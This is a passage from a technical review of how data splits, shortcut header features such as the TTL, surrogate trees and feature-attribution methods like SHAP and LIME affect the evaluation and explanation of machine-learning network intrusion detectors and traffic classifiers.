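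### Shared addresses and the limits of the per-flow split

Keeping flows together does not remove every identifier. Two visits to the same website are separate flows with different source ports, but they often use the same server address. Liu, Mao and colleagues kept each flow within a single set and gave the models its first five packets. When they hid the addresses, ports and protocol, macro-F1 on CSTNET-TLS1.3 fell from 85.2% to 60.0% for ET-BERT and from 92.9% to 74.4% for YaTC.

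Addresses also complicate the comparison between Pcap-Encoder and the other models. Pcap-Encoder's input included them, whereas ET-BERT's had no IP header and those of YaTC, NetMamba and TrafficFormer had anonymised addresses. Without addresses, the macro-F1 of the frozen Pcap-Encoder under the per-flow split fell from 63.7% to 13.0%, below the 24.0% of the frozen TrafficFormer. Its apparent advantage on this task therefore came largely from information that most of the other models lacked. The address is still useful evidence of which website someone visited, as long as the site stays on the same server.

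Pre-trained models may still have something to learn from encrypted traffic, despite low scores under a per-flow split. With addresses and ports hidden, AlignTraffic, a new model by Liu, Mao and colleagues, reached a macro-F1 of 89.2% on whole flows from CSTNET-TLS1.3, compared with 58.5% for simpler classifiers using selected header fields. On single packets from the same dataset, it reached only 25.0%, while the simpler classifiers reached 63.7%. Most of its success on flows depended on the first packet, which can contain an unencrypted part of the server's handshake. Shuffling that packet's payload reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%, whereas shuffling the payloads of the other four reduced it only to 89.0%. A single packet from later in the flow usually lacks this information, so part of the failure in Zhao and colleagues' main test may be due to the difficulty of the task.

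### From websites to attacks

These studies mostly classify websites and applications rather than attacks, but the mechanism also applies to any intrusion detector that labels packets one at a time, since attack packets have sequence numbers too. *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation* (2024) describes two packet-level studies that removed IP addresses, hardware addresses and frame numbers but did not keep each session's packets together when splitting the data. One of them claimed to have isolated its test data but did not make clear how.

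A random packet split probably inflates results more for some attacks than for others. A port scan sends only one or two packets to each port, so most of its flows have few packets to divide between training and test sets, while a long remote-control session may have thousands. But packets from different scan flows can still share other features, such as a fixed header value set by the scanning tool, and splitting by flow would leave these features in both sets.

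Zhao and colleagues' models did not show as large a drop when separating malware from benign traffic in USTC-TFC2016 as they did in the website test. Even with frozen encoders and a per-flow split, all six scored between 97.6% and 100%. Distinguishing two classes is easier than distinguishing 120, and the malware may well differ from the benign traffic in ways that any detector should use. All the malware flows may also carry traces of the environment where the malware ran. A per-flow split would leave these traces in both the training and test sets, so the high scores are compatible with either explanation.

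Many intrusion detectors use flow records instead of packets as input. This avoids splitting a flow's packets between the training and test sets, but the records may still not be independent. Engelen and colleagues found that CICFlowMeter often divided one connection into a main record and an appendix. A random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

### CIC-IDS-2017 with a transformer

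*Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (Moczkodan and Ragab, 2026) examines whether high scores on CIC-IDS-2017 depend on such overlaps. It focuses on transformers, which are neural networks that weigh every element of a sequence against the others. An earlier study had reported 99.2% accuracy with a model that included a transformer, but the study's code gave the transformer sequences of only one element, so it had no sequence to analyse.

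Moczkodan and Ragab grouped the dataset's 2.8 million flow records by address, port and protocol, and treated each group as a conversation. They gave their models windows of 20 consecutive records, with each window labelled according to its last record. In a long conversation, neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 records, so a random split can put nearly identical windows in the training and test sets. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all of a conversation's records in the same set.

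Most conversations were too short to fill a window, so about 73% of the windows needed padding. In the first experiment, the team followed earlier work and filled the gaps with copies of the last record. In the second, they used zeros and, for most models, a mask that makes the model ignore them. The grouped split always used zeros, so only the last two columns below show the effect of the split alone. The scores are macro-F1 over 13 classes.

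| Model | Random split, copied records | Random split, zeros | Grouped split, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Convolutional network | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Leakage between the training and test sets explains almost none of the transformer's decline. Its score fell by about 0.24 when the padding changed and did not fall further when the team kept each conversation within one set. A random forest that read only the last real record scored 0.77 with the random split and 0.78 with the grouped split.

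Moczkodan and Ragab conclude that the transformer exploited the repetition created by the padding. That is plausible, since the number of copies reveals how short a conversation was. But the copied record is also the one whose label the model has to predict, so repeating it up to 19 times draws attention to it, and replacing the copies with zeros removes this help. The experiment shows that the transformer depended on the padding, but not whether it used the padding to infer the length of the conversation or to find the right record.

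The averages obscure a large drop in recall for botnet traffic, from 0.80 to 0.22, in the recurrent networks and the convolutional network. Both the padding (from copied records to zeros) and the split (from random to grouped) changed between these two results, so either could have caused the drop. The same uncertainty applies to the rise in the transformer's false-alarm rate from 0.04% to 2.7%.

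The grouped split may have had little effect because it left similar attacks in both the training and test sets. Many attack tools in CIC-IDS-2017 opened thousands of nearly identical connections, each with its own source port and therefore in its own group. Choi (2026) warns in *FlowCLIP* that even a random flow-level split can leave nearly identical samples in both sets if the data come from a controlled laboratory. The small difference between the last two columns is therefore weak evidence that the models learned attack signatures.

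### What each split rules out

Each way of splitting the data prevents a model from using some links between training and test traffic but leaves others.

| Split | What it keeps together | What it rules out | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random packets | Nothing | Only the reuse of the same packet, if there are no duplicates | Recognition of the flow, recording and machine |
| Per flow | All packets of one flow | Recall of a known flow by its ports or sequence numbers | Server addresses, similar flows from one attack run, often TCP timestamps |
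| Capture-level | All traffic in one recording | Recognition of a particular recording | Machines, tools and schedules shared by several recordings |
| Time-based | Traffic before and after a cut-off date | Training on traffic from the test period | Machines, addresses and tools used in both periods |

TCP timestamps can link training and test flows even under a per-flow split, because some systems use one clock for all their connections. If a browser opens six connections to a website within a second, the six flows may have similar timestamps. Zhao and colleagues gave all flows from one visit the same label, so this link could have helped their models even under the stricter per-flow split. A flooding tool that opens hundreds of connections per second can create the same link between flows in attack data.

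A capture-level split prevents this if no other recording comes from the same machine at nearly the same time. On the dataset of internet-connected devices described earlier, Roy and Minu measured an attack recall of 93.5% with a random flow split and 80.6% with a capture-level split. Their boosted trees could still exploit raw timestamps under the capture-level split, because several recordings fell within the same attack period.

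Time-based splits come closest to how a company would use a detector, which has to be trained on past traffic. Choi used one on 153 million flows that an internet provider recorded over a month, training on the first week and testing on the other three. The task was to predict the domain name a user contacted, and popular domains appear every week.

Attacks in laboratory datasets rarely recur in this way. When Moczkodan and Ragab trained on the first 80% of CIC-IDS-2017 and tested on the rest, only two of the 13 classes appeared in the test set, because the lab had scheduled different attacks on different days. Every model scored between 0.48 and 0.52, close to the score for always choosing the majority class. They rightly attribute these scores to the schedule and do not treat them as a measure of generalisation. Splitting the dataset by day would cause a similar problem, since a model cannot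 learn an attack whose only recording is in the test set. A lab that wants to use the stricter splits has to run each attack several times, preferably on different days and from different machines.

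## Explaining a trained classifier

Statistics about a dataset cannot show which fields a trained detector uses. To find out, researchers commonly run the detector on many inputs and look for a simple description of how its outputs depend on them. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos et al., 2023) distinguishes global explanations of a model's overall behaviour from local explanations of single decisions. A surrogate decision tree gives a global explanation. Feature attribution usually starts with single decisions, although analysts often average the results over many decisions.

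### Imitating a classifier with a small tree

Researchers build a surrogate tree by training a decision tree on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. If the classifier misclassifies a nightly backup as an attack, a good surrogate does too. A surrogate's fidelity is its agreement with the classifier, not its accuracy on the true labels. Jacobs and colleagues compute fidelity as an F1 score, using the classifier's outputs as the correct answers.

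A tree with enough branches can copy almost any classifier, but it is too large to read. The tree that Jacobs and colleagues extracted from a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017 had 899 nodes before they shortened it. Their tool, Trustee, is designed to produce a tree that is small, faithful to the classifier and not too dependent on chance. The steps below use the settings they suggest as a starting point.

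1. Run the classifier on its training data and record the outputs.
2. Draw 30% of these examples at random and set some of them aside for testing.
3. Train a decision tree on the rest to reproduce the recorded outputs.
4. Find the test examples on which the tree and the classifier disagree, and add them to the pool again with the classifier's output, so that later draws are more likely to include them.
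5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 rounds and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
6. Prune this tree to the ten branches that cover the most examples.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 ten times and, from the ten pruned trees, choose the one whose outputs agree best with those of the others on average.

A branch is one complete path through the tree, such as "if the TTL is below 65 and the port is 22, label the flow an attack". Jacobs and colleagues prune the less-used branches because they think these often reflect quirks of the training data. Pruning can also remove the branches that detect rare attacks, since a branch that covers a dozen flows will not rank among the top ten in a large dataset. Balancing the classes beforehand, as the team did for CIC-IDS-2017, reduces this problem.

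Jacobs and colleagues also tested what individual steps contribute. Correcting disagreements made no difference for simple trees, but it shrank the largest ones by roughly 20% and raised their fidelity by two or three percentage points. When the team skipped the final step, choosing a tree by agreement, and ran the rest of the procedure 50 times, most of the resulting trees behaved alike. A few agreed with the others on only about 80% of inputs, and an analyst who ran the procedure once could have ended up with one of those.

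### Three bytes of a VPN classifier

One convolutional network, built to distinguish VPN traffic from other traffic in the ISCX VPN-nonVPN dataset, reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the network and extracted a decision tree with only three conditions, on bytes 43, 47 and 49 (counting from 0). The tree gave the same output as the network on all the test data.

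To interpret the tree, the team had to work out what these bytes contain. The capture program wrote the first 40 bytes of the input, which consist of a 24-byte file header and the 16-byte record that precedes each packet. The packet starts at byte 40. All non-VPN samples have an Ethernet header there, but about 90% of the VPN samples do not, so the same position can hold different fields in different samples.

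| Byte | With an Ethernet header | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Fourth byte of the destination hardware address | Second byte of the IP total length |
| 47 | Second byte of the source hardware address | Second byte of the fragment offset field |
| 49 | Fourth byte of the source hardware address | IP protocol number |

The tree classifies samples using conditions that have nothing to do with VPNs. It first checks whether byte 49 is at most 17. In a VPN sample without an Ethernet header, this byte is the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP, so the condition always holds. In a non-VPN sample, the byte is part of the hardware address of the machine that sent the packet, and is usually larger. Two of the machines had 13 and 2 in this position, so the tree needs its other two conditions to handle these exceptions.

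The team tested this seemingly complete account of a shortcut by replacing the three bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of non-VPN samples. If the network worked like the tree, it would misclassify every VPN sample. They then altered longer stretches of the input.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
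| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes made no difference, so the network either did not use them or had enough other evidence to classify the samples without them. The samples contained plenty of other evidence. In the two that Jacobs and colleagues print, byte 23, which the tree does not use, is 1 for the non-VPN session and 101 for the VPN session. These values are the link types for Ethernet and for packets without a link-layer header, so the capture file's header reveals the class of most samples.

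The larger alterations show that the network depended heavily on the beginning of the input, but they show less clearly which parts of it mattered. The first 128 bytes extend past the packet's headers and usually include some payload or part of a second packet, so the final drop does not come from header fields alone. Jacobs and colleagues liken the result to flipping a coin, but they report a precision of 0.753 and a recall of 0.555 for it, which one would expect if the network gave nearly every sample the same label and about 55% of the samples belonged to that class.

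A decision tree can reproduce every output of a classifier and still misrepresent how it works, because fidelity measures only whether their outputs agree on the available data. In this dataset, a missing Ethernet header changes byte 23, byte 49 and many others together. A tree that uses byte 49 therefore gives the same outputs as a classifier that uses byte 23 or combines 20 different bytes. Only samples in which these bytes conflict could distinguish these cases, and the recordings contain hardly any. Choosing the final tree by agreement does not help either, since two trees can give the same output for every sample while using different bytes.

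The tree was still useful because it led the team to the missing Ethernet headers, a real fault in the dataset that the network's score had concealed. Jacobs and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect three conditions to capture everything the network does, and they treat Trustee's output as a reason to investigate further. They did the same with the trees they extracted from Kitsune and from a detector that reads individual header bits. They also warn that the absence of suspicious conditions in a tree does not prove that a model is sound.

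Wang and colleagues object to this approach because its results depend on the particular classifier and explanation tool. That is true, but BiasSeeker, their alternative, analyses only the dataset and so cannot show whether a given network relied on byte 23. For safety-critical uses, Nadeem and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, that the surrogate be certifiably equivalent to the model. Some researchers have achieved this by extracting finite automata from recurrent networks. An equivalent surrogate would have to match the model on conflicting inputs too, which would close the gap that the VPN case exposed. Nadeem and colleagues found that such surrogates are not yet common in security.

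### Dividing the credit for one decision

Feature attribution gives each input field a score for its contribution to one output. The two flood detectors described earlier, which both use the TTL and the packet rate, can show how the main methods do this. Let *t* be 1 if the TTL is below 65 and 0 otherwise, and let *r* be 1 if the rate exceeds 1,000 packets per second and 0 otherwise. The "or" detector outputs f(t, r) = 1 if either value is 1, and the "and" detector does so only if both are. The flow to explain is a flood from a Linux machine, with t = 1 and r = 1. Both detectors label it an attack.

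SHAP divides the credit by a rule from game theory. It compares the flow with a background flow, here a slow benign one from a Windows machine (t = 0, r = 0), and switches the fields from the background values to the actual ones in every possible order. A field's credit is the average change in the output when its turn comes. With two fields, there are two orders:

credit(t) = ½ × [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ × [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)].

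With the "or" detector, the first field to change raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. With the "and" detector, the output rises only when the second field changes. Averaged over both orders, each field gets a credit of 0.5 in either detector. With 80 fields there are far too many orders to try, so practical versions of SHAP sample combinations or use the model's structure, and they average over many background flows.

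LIME creates variations of the flow, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to variations that resemble the original. With a linear formula, it chooses a, b and c to minimise

Σ wⱼ × [f(tⱼ, rⱼ) − (a + b × tⱼ + c × rⱼ)]²,

where wⱼ is the weight of variation j, and b and c are the scores of the two fields. Suppose the variations are the four possible combinations and each changed field halves the weight. The scores are then 0.33 for each field of the "or" detector and 0.67 for each field of the "and" detector. With equal weights, all four scores would be 0.5. The result therefore depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance, which the user has to choose.

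Integrated gradients is a method for models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each field along the way:

credit(t) = (t − t₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂t dα,

where t₀ is the reference value and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the flow. The two detectors need smooth versions for this, for example t + r − t × r for "or" and t × r for "and". Starting from t = 0 and r = 0, the sensitivity to t falls steadily from 1 to 0 in the "or" version and rises from 0 to 1 in the "and" version. The average is 0.5 in both, so each field again gets 0.5.

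| Method | "Or" detector (TTL / rate) | "And" detector (TTL / rate) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| LIME, weight halved per change | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

Only the "or" detector would catch a flood from a Windows machine, but SHAP and integrated gradients give the same scores for both detectors, and LIME ranks the two fields equally for each detector. The scores therefore cannot show whether detection would fail if the TTL changed.

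### Correlated fields

In a lab that stages all its floods from one Linux machine, the TTL (t) and the packet rate (r) are likely to be correlated. In a hypothetical dataset, half of the flows have t = 1 and r = 1, and the other half have t = 0 and r = 0. A third detector ignores the TTL, so f(t, r) = r.

The version of SHAP described above gives the correct answer here, 0 for the TTL and 1 for the rate, but it has to run the model on flows with a low TTL and a low rate, or a high TTL and a high rate, which never occur in the dataset. Some researchers avoid such combinations by using a conditional version, which averages the output over the flows in the data that match the fields already known, instead of setting unknown fields to background values. Before any field is known, the average output is 0.5. Learning that the TTL is low raises it to 1, because every flow with a low TTL in this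 dataset also has a high rate, and learning the rate then adds nothing. If the rate comes first, it gets the whole increase instead. Averaging over the two orders gives each field a credit of 0.25, even though the model never uses the TTL.

The conditional version would mislead an analyst searching for shortcuts, because it measures what can be inferred about the output from a field rather than how the model uses that field. But the ordinary version has a weakness too, because a neural network may behave arbitrarily on combinations of values that were absent from its training data.

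Correlation between features can also hide a shortcut that a model uses. Suppose a network relies on ten header bytes that all reveal the attacker's machine, and each byte gets a credit of 0.08, while the packet rate gets 0.20. The packet rate ranks first, and a chart of the five most important features would look reassuring, although the ten bytes together account for 80% of the output. Raw packet bytes contain many such duplicates, as both the VPN classifier and the earlier tests of ET-BERT showed. Adding up the credit for related fields before ranking them would reveal the problem, but this requires knowing which fields are related.

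### Flow records that cannot exist

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all run the model on artificial inputs, and their standard forms do not ensure that these inputs could occur on a network. SHAP can combine the protocol from a UDP background flow with the SYN count from the TCP flow it is explaining, producing a UDP flow with SYN flags, which only TCP has. LIME can create a flow whose shortest packet is longer than its longest. Integrated gradients passes through inputs that are half UDP and half TCP when it moves from a UDP reference to a TCP flow.

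*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this matters and sets out four kinds of rule for flow records.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted values | A duration cannot be negative |
| Order | Longest packet ≥ mean packet length ≥ shortest packet |
| Protocol | Flows that do not use TCP have no TCP flags |
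| Arithmetic | The range of packet lengths equals the longest minus the shortest |

If an explanation method uses only valid inputs, meaning traffic that could occur, it provably gives identical explanations for any two models that respond identically to all such inputs. Without this restriction, the explanations can differ even if the models behave the same on all possible traffic. For gradient-based methods, identical outputs on valid inputs are not enough, because the models can still differ in how sharply their outputs change just outside the valid inputs.

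The restriction removes impossible records but keeps unfamiliar ones, which are important for finding shortcuts. A flood with a high TTL may be missing from a dataset but could easily occur on a real network, so an analyst wants to know how the model responds to it. El-Mahmoud and colleagues note that obeying the rules, resembling the data and being reproducible from real packets are separate properties, and they enforce only the first.

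The team built protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method for neural networks. Their version of LIME draws a protocol, samples the other categorical fields from flows with that protocol and adds noise to the numerical fields. It then corrects any values that the protocol doesn't allow, for example by setting the TCP flags of a UDP flow to zero. They compared the standard and protocol-aware versions on a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees, each trained on four datasets.

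To compare repeatability, the team explained the same decisions several times and measured the overlap between the resulting sets of top features, where 1 means identical sets. The table gives averages over the three classifiers, calculated from the team's individual results.

| Dataset | Standard LIME | Protocol-aware LIME |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
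| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Standard LIME was perfectly repeatable for all three classifiers on UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which make up six of the 12 settings. With the protocol-aware version, average repeatability in these six settings fell to 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise this drop, but in the other six settings the average rose from 0.31 to 0.58. The protocol-aware version therefore removed the large differences between datasets rather than making LIME less repeatable in general. This suggests that the perfect scores depended on how standard LIME generated its inputs.

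Impossible records may not have been responsible, because the protocol-aware version changes the sampling as well as repairing violations, and the team did not count how many of standard LIME's inputs broke the rules. Repeatability also varies for other reasons. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) ran standard LIME twice on a neural network trained on a different version of UNSW-NB15, and only 42% of the top ten features were the same. The figure for SHAP was 53%. A second run of either method could therefore have led an analyst to a rather different set of fields.

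El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured faithfulness, or whether the fields with high scores are the ones that affect the model most. They replaced the top-ranked fields with their average values and calculated the correlation between each field's score and the resulting drop in the model's output. In five of the 12 comparisons for LIME, switching to the protocol-aware version changed the sign of the correlation. For the neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the correlation fell from 0.49 to −0.30, so one version would have passed the test and the other would have failed. For the random forest on NSL-KDD, it rose from 0.18 to 0.66.

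This test does not clearly show which version is right, because it has the same flaw as the methods it evaluates. It replaces one field with its average, which can produce an impossible record, such as a flow whose mean packet length exceeds its longest packet. SHAP changed the least between versions. Its average correlation for the neural network was 0.63 in the standard version and 0.62 in the protocol-aware one.

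Explanation methods often disagreed about the same model. For the neural network trained on NSL-KDD, the correlation between LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings was −0.14, slightly below the zero expected of unrelated rankings. Averaged over all pairs of classifiers and methods, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on the dataset. Some of the disagreement in these averages may reflect real differences in which fields the classifiers use.

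### How to tell whether an explanation is right

One way to check an explanation without knowing which inputs the model really uses is to keep only the inputs the explanation names and see whether the model's output stays the same. *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* (Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang, 2025) applies this test to a transformer that identifies types of application from raw bytes in the ISCX VPN data. With 5% of the bytes kept, the output stayed the same for 94.9% of samples when LIME chose the bytes, 97.5% when the team's own method chose them, and 35.7% when they were chosen at random. SHAP did no better than chance, at 33.8%, but its score was exactly the same with 1%, 5% and 10% of the bytes, which suggests a fault in how the team set it up rather than a weakness of SHAP.

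These tests show how a model behaves, but they can be mistaken for evidence about the traffic itself. In another experiment, Ponraj and colleagues used a classifier to predict the country in which traffic was recorded. When they swapped the most influential 10% of bytes between recordings from different countries, the classifier tended to predict the country the bytes came from. The swap had the same effect on two other classifiers, and the team conclude from this that the bytes are truly causal features of each country's traffic. The swap shows that the bytes influence the classifiers, but if all three learned from the same recordings, they could have learned the same artefact, such as the address of the phone used for recording in each country.

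Other researchers judge explanations by whether they make sense. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a method based on formal logic, and defines a correct explanation as one that fits how the attack is known to work. By this standard, SHAP overlooked several features that VoTE-XAI identified, and it was less stable. The standard is reasonable if the detector has learned attack signatures, but an accurate explanation of a detector that has learned a shortcut should look wrong to an expert. A method that always produced plausible explanations would hide the shortcut. Researchers can test a method without relying on plausibility by resetting a neural network's weights to random values and explaining it again. Nadeem and colleagues report that some gradient-based methods still responded to patterns in the input after such a reset, although it had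 erased what the network learned in training.

### Minimum TTL

Even an accurate explanation needs someone to interpret it, as XSEC illustrates. Shreekumar and colleagues designed this neural network to explain its own decisions. It learns a set of masks, each of which selects a few input fields, and compares the selected values with typical patterns for each class. The closest patterns determine the decision and their masks determine the explanation, so there is no need to approximate the finished model from outside. If a mask excludes a field entirely, that field cannot affect the comparison, a stronger guarantee than LIME or SHAP can offer. But all fields that share a mask receive the same score from it, so the explanation cannot show which of them mattered.

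The team tested XSEC on 20,000 flows from a version of UNSW-NB15, where it reached 99.2% accuracy. To illustrate its explanations, they chose the lowest TTL in a flow, which is 31 for most benign flows and often higher, such as 254, for attacks. XSEC listed this field among its three most important ones for both a correctly classified benign flow and a correctly classified attack. Shreekumar and colleagues present this as a success because the explanation includes a feature that separates the classes. But they note that the TTL reflects network paths and host settings, and that it indicates attacks only in this dataset.

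By the definitions used here, the explanation describes an artefact and shows that the model relies on it. An analyst who knew Flood's findings about the TTL in UNSW-NB15 would read it as a warning.

Two of XSEC's errors are consistent with that interpretation. It classified a benign flow with a minimum TTL of 254 as an attack, and it missed an attack with a low minimum TTL (the paper gives both 31 and 0). These are the two kinds of mistake expected in the two-swap test from a model that relies on an artefact. However, two flows are weak evidence, and most of the missed attack's other fields were 0, which may also have contributed to the error. Shreekumar and colleagues attribute the errors to untypical values and suggest that the explanations can help analysts diagnose them.

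They also ran LIME and SHAP on an ordinary neural network that had classified the same two examples correctly. LIME ranked the minimum TTL 10th for the benign flow and 31st for the attack, and SHAP ranked it 8th and 10th. The team count XSEC's higher ranking of the TTL in its favour. But the methods were explaining different models. The ordinary network may have relied less on the TTL, in which case the lower ranks would be accurate and the network preferable.

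### NSL-KDD and CTU-13

Surprising explanations can point to a problem with a dataset's labels rather than with a particular field. *Leveraging Explainable AI Methods Towards Identifying Classification Issues on IDS Datasets* (2023) describes a random forest trained on NSL-KDD whose SHAP explanations differed substantially from what experts would expect. The dataset groups many types of attack into a few classes, and some types had far more records than others in the same class, so the explanation for a class mostly described its most common attack type. A new model trained on the individual attack types performed considerably better, and its explanations were closer to expectations. This closer match does not rule out shortcuts, however, since NSL-KDD could contain artefacts that look plausible.

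Nadeem and colleagues found a more obvious problem in CTU-13. They trained a boosted tree model on flow records that included the start time and source port, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. SHAP showed that the model relied strongly on the start time, source port and destination port. A decision tree with only nine nodes, trained directly on the data, reached 83.6% and also used the start time and source port. Basic knowledge of networks was enough to recognise that neither of these two fields describes an attack. The infected virtual machines in CTU-13 had used a small range of source ports, which made the source port look like a sign of malware.

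The team confirmed the role of the start time on one benign flow that the model had labelled malicious with a probability of 65%. When they changed only its start time, moving it back by four weeks, the model classified it as benign with a probability of 94%. After they deleted both fields and retrained the models, balanced accuracy fell to 74.4% for the boosted trees and to 58.1% for the small tree, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Nadeem and colleagues call this an improvement because the higher scores would not have carried over to new traffic. They kept the destination port, which D'hooge and colleagues would have removed as well.

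Nadeem and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to explain 140 of the original model's decisions, including 40 errors. By their measure, the two methods disagreed on the top three features 25.5% of the time. In one false alarm, SHAP gave the most weight to the connection state, while LIME gave it almost none. The scores alone also did not explain the errors. In one case, the model missed a malicious flow to port 3389, which Microsoft's remote desktop service uses. Attackers often target this service, so an analyst would expect the port to count as evidence of an attack, but SHAP showed that the port had pushed the model strongly towards the benign label. The team found the reason only when they returned to the training data, where nearly all the remote desktop traffic came from benign machines.

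## Altering and removing header fields

An explanation suggests which fields a detector uses, and researchers can check it by altering or removing a field and measuring how detection performance changes. In test-time alteration, they change the field in the test data and rerun the existing model, which can show whether that model uses the field. In removal and retraining, they delete the field from the data and train a new model, which shows whether a model needs the field to score well.

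The results can differ considerably depending on whether the model is retrained, as they did when Zhao and colleagues randomised ET-BERT's flow identifiers. Either test can mislead, as an invented example shows.

### Two TTL fields and a connection rate

Suppose a lab runs all its attacks from a Linux machine and all its benign traffic from Windows machines, each three routers away. Every flow record has three fields: the lowest TTL in the flow, the highest TTL, and the number of connections the sender opened in the past minute. All packets in a flow take the same route, so the two TTLs are always equal, at 61 for attacks and 125 for benign flows. The attacker always opens more than 100 connections per minute, and the Windows machines never do. Each field separates the classes perfectly, so a classifier can fit the training data equally well with any of them.

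Detector A raises an alarm if either TTL is below 65. Detector B computes

score = r + (highest TTL − lowest TTL) / 64,

where r is 1 if the sender opened more than 100 connections and 0 otherwise, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds 0.5. The difference between the TTLs is always 0 in the lab's data, so B effectively uses only the connection rate. Training never corrected the other term because it never affected a result.

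| Change to the attack flows | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest TTL set to 125 | 100% | 0% |
| Both TTLs set to 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Both TTLs deleted from all data, new model trained | 100% | 100% |

Changing only the lowest TTL does not affect A's output, because the highest TTL still triggers the alarm. A researcher who tested one field at a time would wrongly conclude that A does not use the TTL. Such redundancy occurs in practice, as in the VPN classifier, whose score did not change when Jacobs and colleagues altered three bytes.

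The same change makes B miss every attack, since its score becomes 1 + (61 − 125) / 64 = 0. B's apparent dependence on the TTL comes from an impossible input, a flow whose lowest TTL is above its highest. An attack from a Windows machine would have 125 in both fields, and B catches every such attack while A misses them all.

A model retrained without the TTL fields gets a perfect score because it can use the connection rate instead. This is useful to know before building a replacement, but it does not make A safer. Removing only one TTL field would be even less informative, because the retrained model could use the other.

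### Inputs outside the training data

B's misleading drop is an instance of a general problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, criticise a popular way of ranking features, which shuffles the values of one feature among the examples and measures how much the model's error grows:

importance of feature j = Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))].

Here f is the model, yᵢ is the correct answer for example xᵢ, and L measures the error. If two features are correlated, shuffling one of them creates combinations that are absent from the training data. In Hooker and Mentch's example, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender produces records of pregnant men. The model's output for such cases depends on how its learning algorithm extrapolates.

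They demonstrated the effect with simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, so the correct ranking was known. With 2,000 examples and independent features, shuffling ranked the features correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling still gave the correct order for the linear models, but for the forests and neural networks it ranked both correlated features above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a weight 20% larger. B is also linear, but its two TTLs are exact copies of each other, so their separate weights cannot be determined from the training data.

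Hooker and Mentch recommend removing features and retraining, or shuffling a feature only in ways that preserve its relationship with the others. Retraining avoids impossible inputs but replaces the model under investigation. To examine an existing detector, it is better to alter linked fields together and give them values that a real packet could have.

Changing only the TTL in a raw packet makes its IP header checksum wrong. Raising the TTL from 61 to 125, for example, lowers the correct checksum by 16,384, allowing for wrap-around. If researchers leave the old checksum in place, they test the model on a corrupt packet. If they correct it, they have changed two fields, and a drop in accuracy shows only that the model uses at least one of them.

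The replacement value also matters when researchers retrain their models. Wang and colleagues hid fields by setting them to zero or to random values, and apparently fine-tuned their models on the modified data. The table shows how hiding the TTL affected accuracy, averaged over their six datasets.

| Model | TTL kept | TTL set to zero | TTL randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetMamba | 85.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
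| Decision tree | 85.1% | 84.9% | 83.8% |

Both replacements remove the information in the TTL, so the additional loss from random values is probably due to noise, as Wang and colleagues also explain it. A constant is better for retraining, since the new model can learn to ignore it. When testing an existing model, however, a TTL of zero may lower performance simply because the value is unfamiliar.

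### A detector that reads header bits

Holland and colleagues built nPrintML by combining nPrint, their tool that turns each header bit into a feature, with software that automatically selects and tunes models. Its intrusion detector for CIC-IDS-2017 uses 896 features for each of the first five packets in a flow. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced this detector and obtained an F1 score of 0.999, then extracted a surrogate tree with a fidelity of 0.999. The tree's top conditions tested two TTL bits, the third from the left in the first packet and the second from the left in the second packet.

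Writing the TTLs in binary shows what these bits reveal. Jacobs and colleagues print 00100000 for 64 and 01000000 for 128, but these patterns are shifted by one place and stand for 32 and 64. The correct values are 01000000 for 64 and 10000000 for 128.

| TTL | Meaning | Binary | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Linux, no router crossed | 01000000 | 1 | 0 |
| 128 | Windows, no router crossed | 10000000 | 0 | 0 |
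| 63 | Linux, one router crossed | 00111111 | 0 | 1 |
| 127 | Windows, one router crossed | 01111111 | 1 | 1 |

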